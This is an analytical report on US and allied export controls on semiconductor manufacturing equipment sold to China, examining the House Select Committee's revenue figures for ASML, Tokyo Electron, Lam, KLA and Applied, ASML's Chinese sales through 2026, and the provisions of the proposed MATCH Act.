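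Customs data cover smaller suppliers as well as the big five. China imported $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Japan and the Netherlands were the largest sources, and the US share had fallen to 9 percent, from 23 percent in 2016.

Customs data show where equipment was made, so that 9 percent is not the American toolmakers' share. It works out at about $4.6 billion, while Lam alone earned about $6.3 billion in China in fiscal 2024, judging by the committee's figures. Part of Lam's revenue comes from servicing, and customs officers record a machine from its Malaysian factory as Malaysian. An analyst can't use customs data to compare American and non-American companies without knowing where each company's plants are.

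Detailed tariff codes help separate products. An earlier edition of *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* has separate lines for dry etching, chemical vapour deposition and several other kinds of equipment. But some broader codes also include machines for making solar panels and parts for flat-panel display equipment, and some chipmaking equipment falls outside them.

Shipping records can also identify the buyer. Lotze's *Tracing the Import Sources of Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* used bills of lading to trace the equipment that four American chipmakers had imported, and found that 81 percent of it by value came from Japan. Public US bills of lading generally cover sea freight, so the figure may omit machines shipped by air. A similar study of SMIC would need Chinese shipment records, which are much harder to obtain.

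SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, put worldwide equipment billings at $117.1 billion in 2024. The committee estimated the five toolmakers' market share by dividing their revenue of $97.5 billion by that total. The estimate may be too high, because the companies' revenue includes servicing, while SEMI's total covers only equipment.

Totals for China also differ in what they count. The committee's $38 billion covers five companies, mostly by fiscal year, and includes services. Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) reports imports of $49.2 billion for 2024. The difference of about $11 billion therefore doesn't measure what smaller foreign suppliers sold.

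Analysts could in principle check the toolmakers' figures against the accounts of Chinese fabs. SMIC publishes its capital spending, but that includes buildings and advance payments as well as delivered machines. SwaySure and Pengxinxu aren't listed on a stock exchange and publish much less.

Calculating both counts properly requires the data that Congress requested. In November 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the five companies for their revenue from China, licence filings and equipment models from fiscal 2022 onwards, according to DIGITIMES. The committee depended on the companies' cooperation, which all five eventually gave, though its leaders complained in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (February 2025) that Lam had missed agreed deadlines. The committee assumed that the figures were accurate and has kept the records private, so outsiders can check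 its arithmetic only where it published enough numbers.

### What a causal claim needs

If ASML and Tokyo Electron sell more to a fab after BIS lists it, an analyst has to estimate what they would have sold without the listing before attributing the increase to it. A fab that was already expanding might have bought more from all its suppliers anyway.

One way to make this estimate is to compare how sales to the listed fab and to a similar unlisted fab changed. In this invented example, "before" and "after" are the years on either side of the listing, and revenue is in millions of dollars.

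| Seller and buyer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US toolmaker to listed fab | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| US toolmaker to unlisted fab | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Non-US toolmaker to listed fab | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Non-US toolmaker to unlisted fab | 100 | 120 | +20 |

Without the listing, each toolmaker would presumably have sold the fab 20 more, as it did to the unlisted fab. The estimated effect is therefore −60 − 20 = −80 for the US toolmaker and +60 − 20 = +40 for the non-US toolmaker. About half of the US toolmaker's lost sales went to the non-US toolmaker, and the rest went to other suppliers or were never made.

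Comparing the two toolmakers directly gives a difference of 120, because this adds the American toolmaker's loss to the foreign one's gain. If a $10 million order moves from Lam to Tokyo Electron, that difference grows by $20 million. It is a fair measure of how unevenly a listing affects competitors, but it overstates how much business moved between them.

The method depends on assumptions that Albertson and colleagues set out for their own study of listed Chinese firms:

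- Companies did not change their behaviour before the listing because they expected it.
- Without the listing, sales to the listed and unlisted fabs would have followed similar trends.
- There are unlisted fabs similar enough to serve as a comparison.

The paper compared listed firms with firms that BIS had not yet listed, and found that a listing reduced revenue by 58 percent. This result provides little evidence about the newest fabs in the committee's investigation. The paper included only firms with at least three years of data after their listing, and the data ended in 2024, so it excluded every firm listed that December.

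Crosignani and colleagues compared American suppliers that had a newly listed Chinese customer with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after the listing. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent. In allied countries, suppliers' revenue rose by roughly 14 to 17 percent after a Chinese customer was listed, depending on the comparison, but the estimate for all non-US suppliers was much smaller and statistically weak.

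This supports the idea that allied suppliers gain from American listings, though it doesn't measure the gain for ASML or Tokyo Electron. The study covers many industries and uses each supplier's total revenue, so some of the increase could have come from customers unconnected to the listing.

### Weak points in a comparison of toolmakers

Stockpiling violates the assumption that customers don't change their purchases in anticipation of a listing. If a fab normally buys $100 million of equipment a year, but buys $150 million in the year before an expected listing and $50 million in the year after, its purchases fall by two-thirds even though its two-year total is the same as usual. An analyst should therefore look at several years on each side of the listing, and check whether purchases from US and non-US toolmakers had already begun to diverge before it.

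Because of backlogs, a delivery may reflect a purchasing decision made long before. Some toolmakers told the committee that their Chinese sales rose in 2023 and 2024 because customers elsewhere had cut spending, which let them ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Order dates would show whether a listed fab turned to a foreign supplier after the listing or was receiving tools it had already ordered.

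Product differences limit which companies an analyst can compare. A fab can replace a Lam etcher with one from Tokyo Electron, but it has no American alternative to ASML's lithography machines. A rise in ASML's sales to a listed fab could therefore reflect demand for lithography rather than orders diverted from American companies, and adding ASML's figures to Tokyo Electron's would make the two hard to tell apart. Analysts should compare each type of equipment separately and exclude ASML's lithography sales from any estimate of orders lost by American companies.

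The controls also affect the comparison groups. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment rules in 2023, so their toolmakers don't show what would have happened without restrictions. Sales to unlisted Chinese fabs can also change in response to the controls, which biases the estimate. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers with a listed customer ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with other Chinese customers, which would lower these sales. In the chip industry, sales to unlisted fabs can instead rise when a listed fab's orders move to an unlisted sister company.

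Five toolmakers are very few for a statistical test. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so even if ASML and Tokyo Electron had the two largest increases, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. Quarterly data for each pair of toolmaker and fab would provide many more observations, although the quarters for one pair are not independent. The committee may hold enough data for such a test, but it has published only totals.

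## What the sales figures show

The House Select Committee on the CCP published results for two ways of counting restricted customers. In 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron earned far more than the three American toolmakers did from customers that were already restricted when they bought. But if the count includes every customer restricted by February 2025, Lam and KLA depended on these customers about as much as the foreign companies did.

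The committee did not examine whether any of the sales were legal, and it alleged no violations. All five toolmakers told the committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

### The committee's results

The table uses fiscal years and the committee's fixed exchange rates. The committee gave only the percentage change for several 2022 figures, so the amounts marked "about" or "under" are estimates calculated from the 2024 figures.

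| Measure | Count | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's revenue from restricted customers | Restricted at the time of sale | Not published | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron's revenue from restricted customers | Restricted at the time of sale | Not published | $1.23 billion |
| The two together | Restricted at the time of sale | Under $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together | Restricted at the time of sale, with a different list for Applied | About $1.8 billion | $786 million |
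| Share of worldwide revenue, ASML and Tokyo Electron | Currently restricted (February 2025) | Not published | 19% |
| Share of worldwide revenue, Lam and KLA | Currently restricted (February 2025) | Not published | 20% |
| Share of Chinese revenue, all except Applied | Currently restricted (February 2025) | | 45% for 2022 to 2024 combined |
| All five toolmakers' revenue from China | Every Chinese customer | About $23 billion | $38 billion |
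| All five toolmakers' revenue from Chinese state-owned companies | Every state-owned customer | $9.5 billion | $26.2 billion |

The last row comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). That row has no direct bearing on licences, because state ownership alone doesn't put a company on any of the three lists.

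The most informative comparison uses only 2024 sales, so it doesn't depend on any trend. That year, ASML and Tokyo Electron received 19 percent of their worldwide revenue from customers that were restricted by February 2025, including 9 percent from customers already restricted at the time. For the American companies Lam and KLA, the figures were 20 percent and 2 percent. So nearly half of the foreign companies' sales to this group went to customers already on a list, compared with about a tenth of the American companies' sales. This is the committee's best evidence that a US listing holds back American suppliers much more than foreign ones.

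Lam, an American company, overtakes its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron if the count includes customers restricted later. Customers on the lists by February 2025 provided about $3.0 billion of Tokyo Electron's revenue in fiscal 2024, or 51.3 percent of its revenue from China. Lam earned $3.7 billion from the same group, mostly before the US government had restricted these customers.

By the committee's percentages, the share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue that came from customers restricted at the time of sale grew by half, from roughly 16 to 24 percent. Since the dollar amount from those customers more than tripled, the two companies' total Chinese revenue must have more than doubled. Even if the restricted share had stayed the same, their revenue from restricted customers would have at least doubled.

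American toolmakers also sold more to China as a whole, even though they lost business with listed fabs. Subtracting ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue from the five-company total leaves about $20.6 billion for the three American companies in 2024, up from at least $14 billion in 2022, an increase of up to 45 percent.

### How far American sales fell

According to the committee's main text, American sales to customers restricted at the time of sale fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024. According to its note 86, however, these sales grew by 16 percent, while sales counted using the current list of restricted customers fell.

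The committee most likely swapped its two definitions when it wrote the note. Switching the labels back makes the note agree with the main text that time-of-sale revenue fell, and the 16 percent growth then applies to the current list. The figures in the main text are also consistent with each other. The committee puts these sales at 3.4 percent of the three companies' worldwide revenue in 2022 and 1.5 percent in 2024. Combined with a 56 percent fall in the dollar value of these sales, those shares imply worldwide revenue of about $52 billion in both years, close to what the companies reported.

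The 56 percent may still be too high, because Applied's 2022 figure may include customers that were not yet restricted. The effect could be large, since Applied probably accounted for much of the $1.8 billion that the three companies earned in 2022. Between fiscal 2022 and early 2025, Lam earned about $2.5 billion from customers that were restricted at the time of sale, based on the committee's percentages. About $1.7 billion of that came in 2023 and 2024, which leaves at most $0.8 billion for 2022. KLA averaged only 1 percent of its revenue from such customers.

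If, for example, $500 million of Applied's 2022 figure came from YMTC before BIS listed it, excluding that amount would reduce the American decline from 56 percent to 39 percent. Sales would still have fallen, but nobody outside the committee can say by how much.

American sales did not fall steadily either. Lam's revenue from customers restricted at the time of sale reached about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2023, or 7.5 percent of its worldwide revenue, then dropped to around 3 percent the next year. The October 2022 equipment rules and the listing of YMTC both came during fiscal 2023, which ended in June 2023. The committee doesn't explain the peak. Lam may have had licences to sell to SMIC's older production lines, since BIS approved many applications for SMIC in those years.

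### Lam's customers in 2023 and 2024

The committee gives more detail about Lam than about any other company. It suggests that Lam "may have shifted" sales from restricted companies to others that were replacing them. The committee's percentages allow a fuller breakdown of Lam's Chinese revenue, in billions of dollars.

| Lam's customers in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
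| Restricted at the time of sale | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | 0.4 | 3.3 | +2.9 |
| All others | 2.7 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | 4.4 | 6.3 | +1.9 |

Lam's sales to companies that the US government restricted only later rose by about $2.9 billion. That is more than Lam's total growth in China, because sales to customers already under restrictions fell by $900 million and sales to everyone else hardly changed. The committee describes a gain of $2 billion from other customers, but that figure is the net growth in sales to all currently restricted customers, including those Lam was losing.

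This pattern fits the committee's explanation. Pengxinwei's sister companies stayed off the Entity List until December 2024, so Lam could have lost orders from one fab in Huawei's network and gained orders from another.

However, the committee doesn't name the customers behind the $3.3 billion, and some of them may not have been substitutes for SMIC or YMTC. Its list includes CXMT, which had been in the memory market for years and was expanding its DRAM business. If CXMT placed most of Lam's new orders, they mainly reflect that expansion. A breakdown by customer would settle the question, and the committee presumably has one.

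The committee says its finding about Lam does not imply a breach of any law. Lam must follow US rules on advanced production as well as the Entity List, but no Entity List restrictions applied to these customers when they bought.

### What ASML sold to China

ASML's restricted revenue was more than twice Tokyo Electron's, and its machines have more effect on what a fab can make. The committee calculated the share of ASML's lithography machines sold to China each year.

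| China's share of ASML's machines, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

About 247 of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China, which provided 36 percent of the company's revenue. These figures cover every customer in China, including foreign-owned fabs and Chinese fabs that are not on any list.

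The immersion figures matter most for chip production. The Dutch controls of 2023 changed which models Chinese fabs bought but did not reduce the fabs' share of ASML's immersion sales.

### The dip in early 2025

Figures through March and April 2025 suggest that ASML and Tokyo Electron were earning less from restricted customers than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The committee calls the decrease "slight" in its summary. It says revenue may have fallen because the companies were adjusting to the new listings, delaying Chinese sales until later in the year, or beginning a lasting change.

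In December 2024 the United States listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which had all been major customers, and their purchases then counted as sales to restricted companies. If ASML and Tokyo Electron had kept selling to everyone at the old rate, the time-of-sale count would have risen instead of dipping.

But ASML was selling less to China overall at the time. China provided 24 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 36 percent in 2024. The dip could therefore reflect fewer deliveries to all Chinese customers rather than special caution about listed ones. The committee itself thought the two companies were unlikely to stop supplying the newly listed fabs, since neither had a general legal duty to stop.

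### ASML's Chinese sales through 2026

The committee's customer data end in spring 2025. ASML and Tokyo Electron publish sales by country or region. Those figures show how the Chinese market has developed since then, but not which fabs are buying.

Reports of China's share of ASML's sales don't all use the same total. Taipei Times (2025) reported that China's share of overall sales rose from 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* correctly gives the 42 percent as a share of system sales, meaning machines without servicing, down from 47 percent a year earlier. System sales were nearly €5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, so China bought about €2.3 billion of machines. Applying the percentage to ASML's total sales of €7.5 billion would overstate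 the figure by about €800 million.

| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | All revenue |
| First quarter of 2025 | 24% | All revenue |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 27% | Machine sales |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | Machine sales |
| 2026 (ASML's forecast) | About 20% | All revenue |

The jump from 27 to 42 percent shows that a single quarter is a poor guide to ASML's Chinese business. In October 2025 ASML expected Chinese demand in 2026 to be significantly lower than in 2024 and 2025. It has since forecast a Chinese share of about 20 percent, most recently with its third-quarter results in October 2026, as Zhang reported.

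Most of the drop from 36 percent comes from ASML's growth elsewhere. ASML (2026) reported total sales of €8.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and €9.3 billion for the second. Third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). ASML now expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

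ASML expects China to account for 20 percent of its total sales, which would be about €8.9 billion. In 2024, it earned about €10.2 billion there, or 36 percent of its €28.3 billion total. China's share would therefore fall by almost half, while ASML's sales there would fall by only about an eighth.

When ASML raised its total forecast in July 2026, finance chief Roger Dassen kept the Chinese share at about 20 percent, so forecast sales to China also rose. Most of the extra demand came from domestically led logic chip production, according to 东方财富网's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026), a Chinese market report. SMIC and Hua Hong make logic chips, but so do fabs that are not on any US list.

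In 2024, about a quarter of ASML's Chinese revenue came from customers already restricted, and the committee's totals imply that nearly half came from customers restricted by February 2025. Applying those shares to the €8.9 billion forecast for 2026 gives a rough range of €2.3 billion to €4.3 billion in sales to restricted customers. ASML may have gained or lost large customers since 2024, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

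According to the committee, China provided 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in fiscal 2024, the highest share among the five toolmakers. That fiscal year ended in March 2024, nine months before BIS listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn.

### Did foreign suppliers take the Americans' sales?

The committee argues that US controls put American toolmakers at a disadvantage because foreign toolmakers are free to sell what American ones can't. A stronger claim is that ASML and Tokyo Electron took the orders American companies lost.

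American revenue from customers restricted at the time of sale fell by about $1.0 billion between 2022 and 2024, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose by at least $2.8 billion combined. Even if all the revenue the American companies lost had gone to those two, it would account for little more than a third of their increase.

That calculation may understate the American loss, because American companies could have expected to sell more as the market grew. The five toolmakers' Chinese revenue rose by 66 percent over the period. If the American companies' sales to restricted customers had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $3.0 billion in 2024, which is $2.2 billion above the actual figure. The inflated starting figure for Applied makes this estimate too high, but the true loss could still be well above $1.0 billion.

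ASML is the larger problem for the claim because it earned 71 percent of the two companies' combined restricted revenue in 2024 and has no American competitor in its main business. Its machines can also increase demand for American ones, because a fab that adds lithography capacity needs more etching, deposition and inspection equipment.

Tokyo Electron's sales are therefore the best test of whether foreign suppliers took the business the American companies lost. The committee didn't publish Tokyo Electron's 2022 figure, but if the company's restricted revenue tripled along with the pair's, it rose by about $0.8 billion. That increase is large enough to include a good part of the lost business, but it would also include sales Tokyo Electron would have won anyway, such as tracks, which none of the three American companies makes.

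In the committee's customer lists, Pengxinwei, the Huawei-linked logic fab that BIS listed in December 2022, was among the top 30 Chinese customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron between 2022 and 2024, but not of any of the American companies. Its sister companies SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which BIS listed two years later, were top customers of all five suppliers. This is what we would expect if the listing had stopped American suppliers from selling to Pengxinwei while foreign ones continued. The committee doesn't reveal what Pengxinwei bought or when, so it isn't clear how many of those orders an American company could have filled.

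#### Backlogs and new listings

Some toolmakers told the committee about a backlog of orders from 2021 and 2022, which could explain much of the overall rise in sales to China. But it doesn't explain why American and foreign companies' sales to restricted customers moved in opposite directions, unless the foreign companies had much larger backlogs from those customers.

A backlog also only partly explains ASML's sales to China. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i surged in 2024, so new orders were arriving while ASML worked through old ones. ASML still expects about €8.9 billion from China in 2026, and orders from 2021 and 2022 are unlikely to account for much of that.

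Additions to the lists explain another part of the increase in foreign companies' restricted sales. For example, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to YMTC counted as restricted in fiscal 2024, while almost none did in fiscal 2022. YMTC's listing should also have raised American companies' restricted sales, but they fell, which suggests that American companies cut their sales sharply.

#### Stockpiling

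According to heise online, ASML's revenue from China rose sharply before export restrictions tightened. The committee believes that China was stockpiling lithography machines just below the restricted level, and the rise in China's share of immersion machines from 26 to 70 percent fits that view.

Stockpiling should bring a slump later, once the fabs have more machines than they need. ASML forecasts a fairly small decline from 2024 to 2026, so most of the demand for machines seems to have lasted. Fabs may still be stockpiling because they fear new restrictions, or they may be expanding to meet demand for chips. Zhang cites customs data showing that China's chip exports doubled in value in the first eight months of 2026, to $257 billion. The average price per chip nearly doubled, so the number of chips rose by only about 4 percent. Such prices give fabs a strong commercial reason to add capacity,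 even without the threat of controls.

A fab that expected BIS to list it had more reason to rush its purchases from American suppliers than from Japanese ones, since it could usually keep buying from Japan after the listing. Part of the later fall in American sales may therefore be due to early buying.

#### What other studies add

The best statistical evidence is still Crosignani and colleagues' estimate that a US listing raised allied suppliers' revenue by at least 14 percent, but it can't apply directly to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The two companies had combined revenue of about $45 billion in 2024, so a 14 percent gain would be more than $5 billion, which exceeds everything they earned that year from customers restricted at the time of sale. The typical supplier in the study is probably far smaller than either company.

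CSIS used market shares to compare toolmakers. Those shares can show that one country's suppliers grew faster in China than another's, but not who would have won a listed fab's order if American companies had been free to compete for it.

Some orders lost in China may also move to other countries. In 2022, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were excluded from growth, the fabs "would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a temporary interruption. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar argument that year. If they were right, an American toolmaker could lose an order from SMIC and later sell the same machine to a fab in Taiwan or the United States.

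That argument is stronger for ASML in 2026 than when Wennink made it, because the company can't build machines fast enough to meet demand. It plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines, now about 130 a year, by 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into a further 30 percent for 2028. If ASML didn't ship a machine to China, it could probably sell it elsewhere, though perhaps not at once, since fabs outside China need a different mix of machines.

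On this evidence, American listings clearly reduced American sales to the listed fabs, while foreign companies continued to supply them. Tokyo Electron probably gained some of the lost orders. But most of the foreign revenue came from lithography machines that American companies don't make, so most of it did not replace American sales.

### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

Chinese suppliers could also have taken orders that American companies lost. Between 2020 and 2023, their share of the Chinese market rose from 6 to 14 percent and their share of the world market from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. The committee took these figures from CSIS and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

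The Chinese companies grew quickly from a small base, but foreign suppliers still held 86 percent of the Chinese market in 2023, down from 94 percent three years earlier. Foreign sales to China still rose over that period if the whole market grew by more than about 9 percent. The five toolmakers' Chinese revenue rose by far more than 9 percent between 2022 and 2024.

State money has supported the Chinese companies throughout. The committee estimates that China's main semiconductor investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014, including $48 billion in the latest. SiCarrier, a toolmaker owned by the Shenzhen city government, has subsidiaries in etching, chemicals, optics and lithography, and SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype DUV machine from one of them. The committee writes that SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion for a 25% stake in one subsidiary,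 but the headline of the Reuters article it cites says only that the company was seeking that amount.

Some Chinese equipment is also reaching customers abroad. The committee reviewed reports that ACM Research, which it describes as a Chinese toolmaker, had sold equipment to a chipmaker with US operations, and that the chipmaker had certified the machines for its production line.

Toolmakers argue that export controls speed up this growth, because a fab cut off from foreign equipment has to buy from Chinese companies, which gives them revenue and experience. The committee replies that Beijing was already spending as much as the industry could usefully absorb. It also thinks partial controls are the worst option, because Chinese companies can concentrate on the few machines that fabs can't import while the fabs keep using foreign equipment for everything else. Broad controls, in its view,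 would force China to replace every type of machine at once, with fewer working fabs to test the replacements in.

In October 2026, ASML's Dassen warned that tighter US controls would speed up Chinese competition, while chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked the motivation, according to *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), an article by the Chinese news organisation Caixin (财新网). Both can be right if Chinese fabs have little interest in untested local machines as long as they can buy ASML's. But Beijing set targets for domestic lithography in 2015, which shows that the government, at least, wanted Chinese-made machines before the controls began.

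The market shares combine listed fabs with unlisted ones and lithography with simpler equipment, so they can't show whether export controls were the main cause of Chinese toolmakers' gains. If they were, those toolmakers should have gained most at the fabs BIS had listed and in the types of machine those fabs could no longer import. Testing this would require purchasing data for individual fabs.

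## The MATCH Act and its deadline for allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment-making allies a fixed period to match US controls on China. If an ally missed the deadline, the US government would have to apply its own rules to that country's machines, parts and servicing.

As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. A senior House Republican had released an annual defence bill containing it on 8 December, and the House could vote on the bill as soon as that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Senate's draft had identical export control language (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*).

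The act would put into law much of what the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended in 2025. The committee wanted allied governments to adopt country-wide controls. It also wanted the US government to restrict the affiliates of listed fabs, limit servicing and stop components from reaching Chinese toolmakers. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026, and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, co-sponsored it. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, followed with a Senate version on 13 April.

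### The machines and fabs covered

The original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers a machine or component only if the US government can bring it under the EAR and no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes a comparable product in high volume. The first condition excludes very little, because a product meets it if it contains any controlled US content or a chip that presumably depends on American technology.

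The bill covers some equipment whatever officials conclude about Chinese alternatives:

- everything that already needs a US licence for any buyer in China;
- all DUV immersion machines, however accurate;
- tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias for stacked memory;
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures, chiefly for NAND;
- tools that deposit cobalt, a metal used in a chip's finest wiring.

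The entry for immersion machines goes further than Dutch law, which leaves out models with an overlay above 2.40 nm and lets the government license the rest.

For certain fabs, the bill goes beyond this equipment and covers every item the United States can bring under the EAR, including generic parts. These fabs include any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced-node chips, and all plants of Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, whatever they make. The bill names Huawei and Hua Hong, and covers the other three by referring to an earlier law. CXMT would therefore face comprehensive restrictions without being on the Entity List.

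Chinese toolmakers get the same treatment. The House bill's non-binding introduction names ten of them, including Naura, AMEC and the lithography company SMEE, but the binding part covers all Chinese toolmakers.

Another clause extends the restrictions to companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with any of these firms. Read literally, it could cover a European chipmaker's fab in Europe if the chipmaker had a technology agreement with Huawei. The sponsors probably didn't intend that, and Baumgartner's later text omits the clause.

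Country-wide controls would exempt fabs in China that non-Chinese companies own and operate, such as SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, but only if the fabs exist when the act becomes law.

### What happens before the deadline

The House bill sets this timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

1. US officials immediately start asking allied governments to adopt the controls.
2. By day 60, BIS and the State Department, working with the Defense and Energy Departments, list the covered equipment and fabs.
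3. By day 90, they brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies.
4. By day 150, they extend the controls on American-made equipment, and either certify that every equipment-making ally has matched the US controls or give Congress a list of those that haven't.
5. For the allies on that list, they issue rules that impose the US controls.

If the act took effect on 1 January 2027, day 150 would be 31 May.

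An ally can meet the test by copying the American controls, with a licence requirement and a policy of refusing every application, or by adopting other measures with "the same practical effect". The second option would let the Netherlands keep its country-neutral law and case-by-case reviews as long as it refused the relevant applications. But the bill would still require it to stop deliveries of generic parts to SMIC, and Dutch law doesn't normally require a licence for those parts.

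BIS and the State Department decide whether an ally has done enough. A toolmaker would struggle to challenge their decision in court, because the House bill carries over an existing rule that exempts export control decisions from most judicial review.

The two agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agree. The agencies must certify that the delay serves national security and that an allied government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. They must also report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. A government that refused to cooperate would therefore give them no grounds for an extension.

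After the deadline, BIS could claim jurisdiction directly over Dutch machines, which would end the exemption that the Netherlands has had since December 2024. It could also forbid American suppliers to sell ASML essential parts for machines bound for China. Restricting parts has a firmer basis in international law because they come from US territory. BIS could lift the rules if the ally later adopted matching controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened those controls.

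### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same basic design as the House bill but limits the servicing ban to equipment from countries that missed the deadline. The House bill has no such limit, so ASML could lose its Chinese service business because South Korea had failed to act.

The Senate bill also sets two tests that Chinese machines must pass before a product can come off the list. Chinese companies must be able to meet 75 percent of demand in the countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere must be at least as willing to buy the Chinese machine as the market leader's. Few Chinese machines are likely to pass the second test soon.

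Baumgartner softened his bill before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered it in April. His replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days and replaces the policy of denial with a presumption of denial. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. It appears to still cover all immersion machines, because it refers to an existing control on older models but leaves out the condition on overlay. It also adds a protection for American companies, stating that nothing in the act directs BIS to adopt unilateral controls that allied controls don't match in practice.

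In June he offered a similar text as an amendment to the defence bill, which required US officials to consult allies when choosing the equipment and fabs (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

The version of the MATCH Act now before Congress is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Stan gives its main terms, but press reports leave out several details that would determine how strict it is.

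| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April | Defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Licence applications for covered equipment | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
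| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no set policy | Licence |
| Chipmakers named or covered by reference | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, where US controls already applied | Not reported |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Existing ones exempt | Existing ones exempt | Existing ones exempt | Exempt |
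| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | After five years |

The shorter deadline has returned, but not necessarily the rest of the April bill. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December text was softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy.

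### An immersion machine already in China

Suppose ASML lawfully sold SMIC an NXT:1980i in 2022 and still services it from the Netherlands. The table shows which licences ASML needs now and which it would need after the deadline if the Dutch government had not matched the US controls.

| Work on the machine | Now | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A Dutch engineer makes a repair without new parts | No US licence; a Dutch one if the work transfers controlled technology | US licence, plus any Dutch one |
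| ASML sends a Dutch part designed for this machine | Dutch licence | US and Dutch licences |
| ASML sends a generic American pump | US licence | US licence |
| Staff in Veldhoven update the machine's software remotely | Dutch licence if the software is specially designed | US licence, plus any Dutch one |

The bills define servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, training and advice on maintenance. Under either April bill, BIS would have to refuse all the applications in the last column. The House substitute would let BIS approve servicing, for example so that ASML's engineers can still see how SMIC uses the machine. The December text requires a licence, and how much ASML could still do would depend on the review policy.

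If the Netherlands matched the April controls in time, the Dutch government would block the same work. SMIC would be no better off, but ASML could cite Dutch law as its reason for refusing.

ASML could still service the same model at SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi under the exemption for foreign-owned plants.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the bill want American and allied companies to face the same rules. The select committee's sales figures support the complaint that the rules are unequal, but equal rules would not necessarily bring American companies more business. The act would also tighten controls on American equipment, and American companies don't make lithography machines. They would mainly be protected from losing more etching and deposition orders to Tokyo Electron.

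The sponsors also expect country-wide controls to make diversion harder. Officials would no longer have to check whether Chinese buyers were telling the truth about their owners or production lines. Smuggling would still be possible, but an immersion machine is much harder to hide than a box of chips because it is large and depends on its maker for service.

Baumgartner says the MATCH Act is meant to keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China. In August, three conservative groups asked House leaders to keep the act and two bills on AI chips in the final defence bill. One of the groups, American Compass, argued that Chinese actors were exploiting gaps in the current controls. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the three bills.

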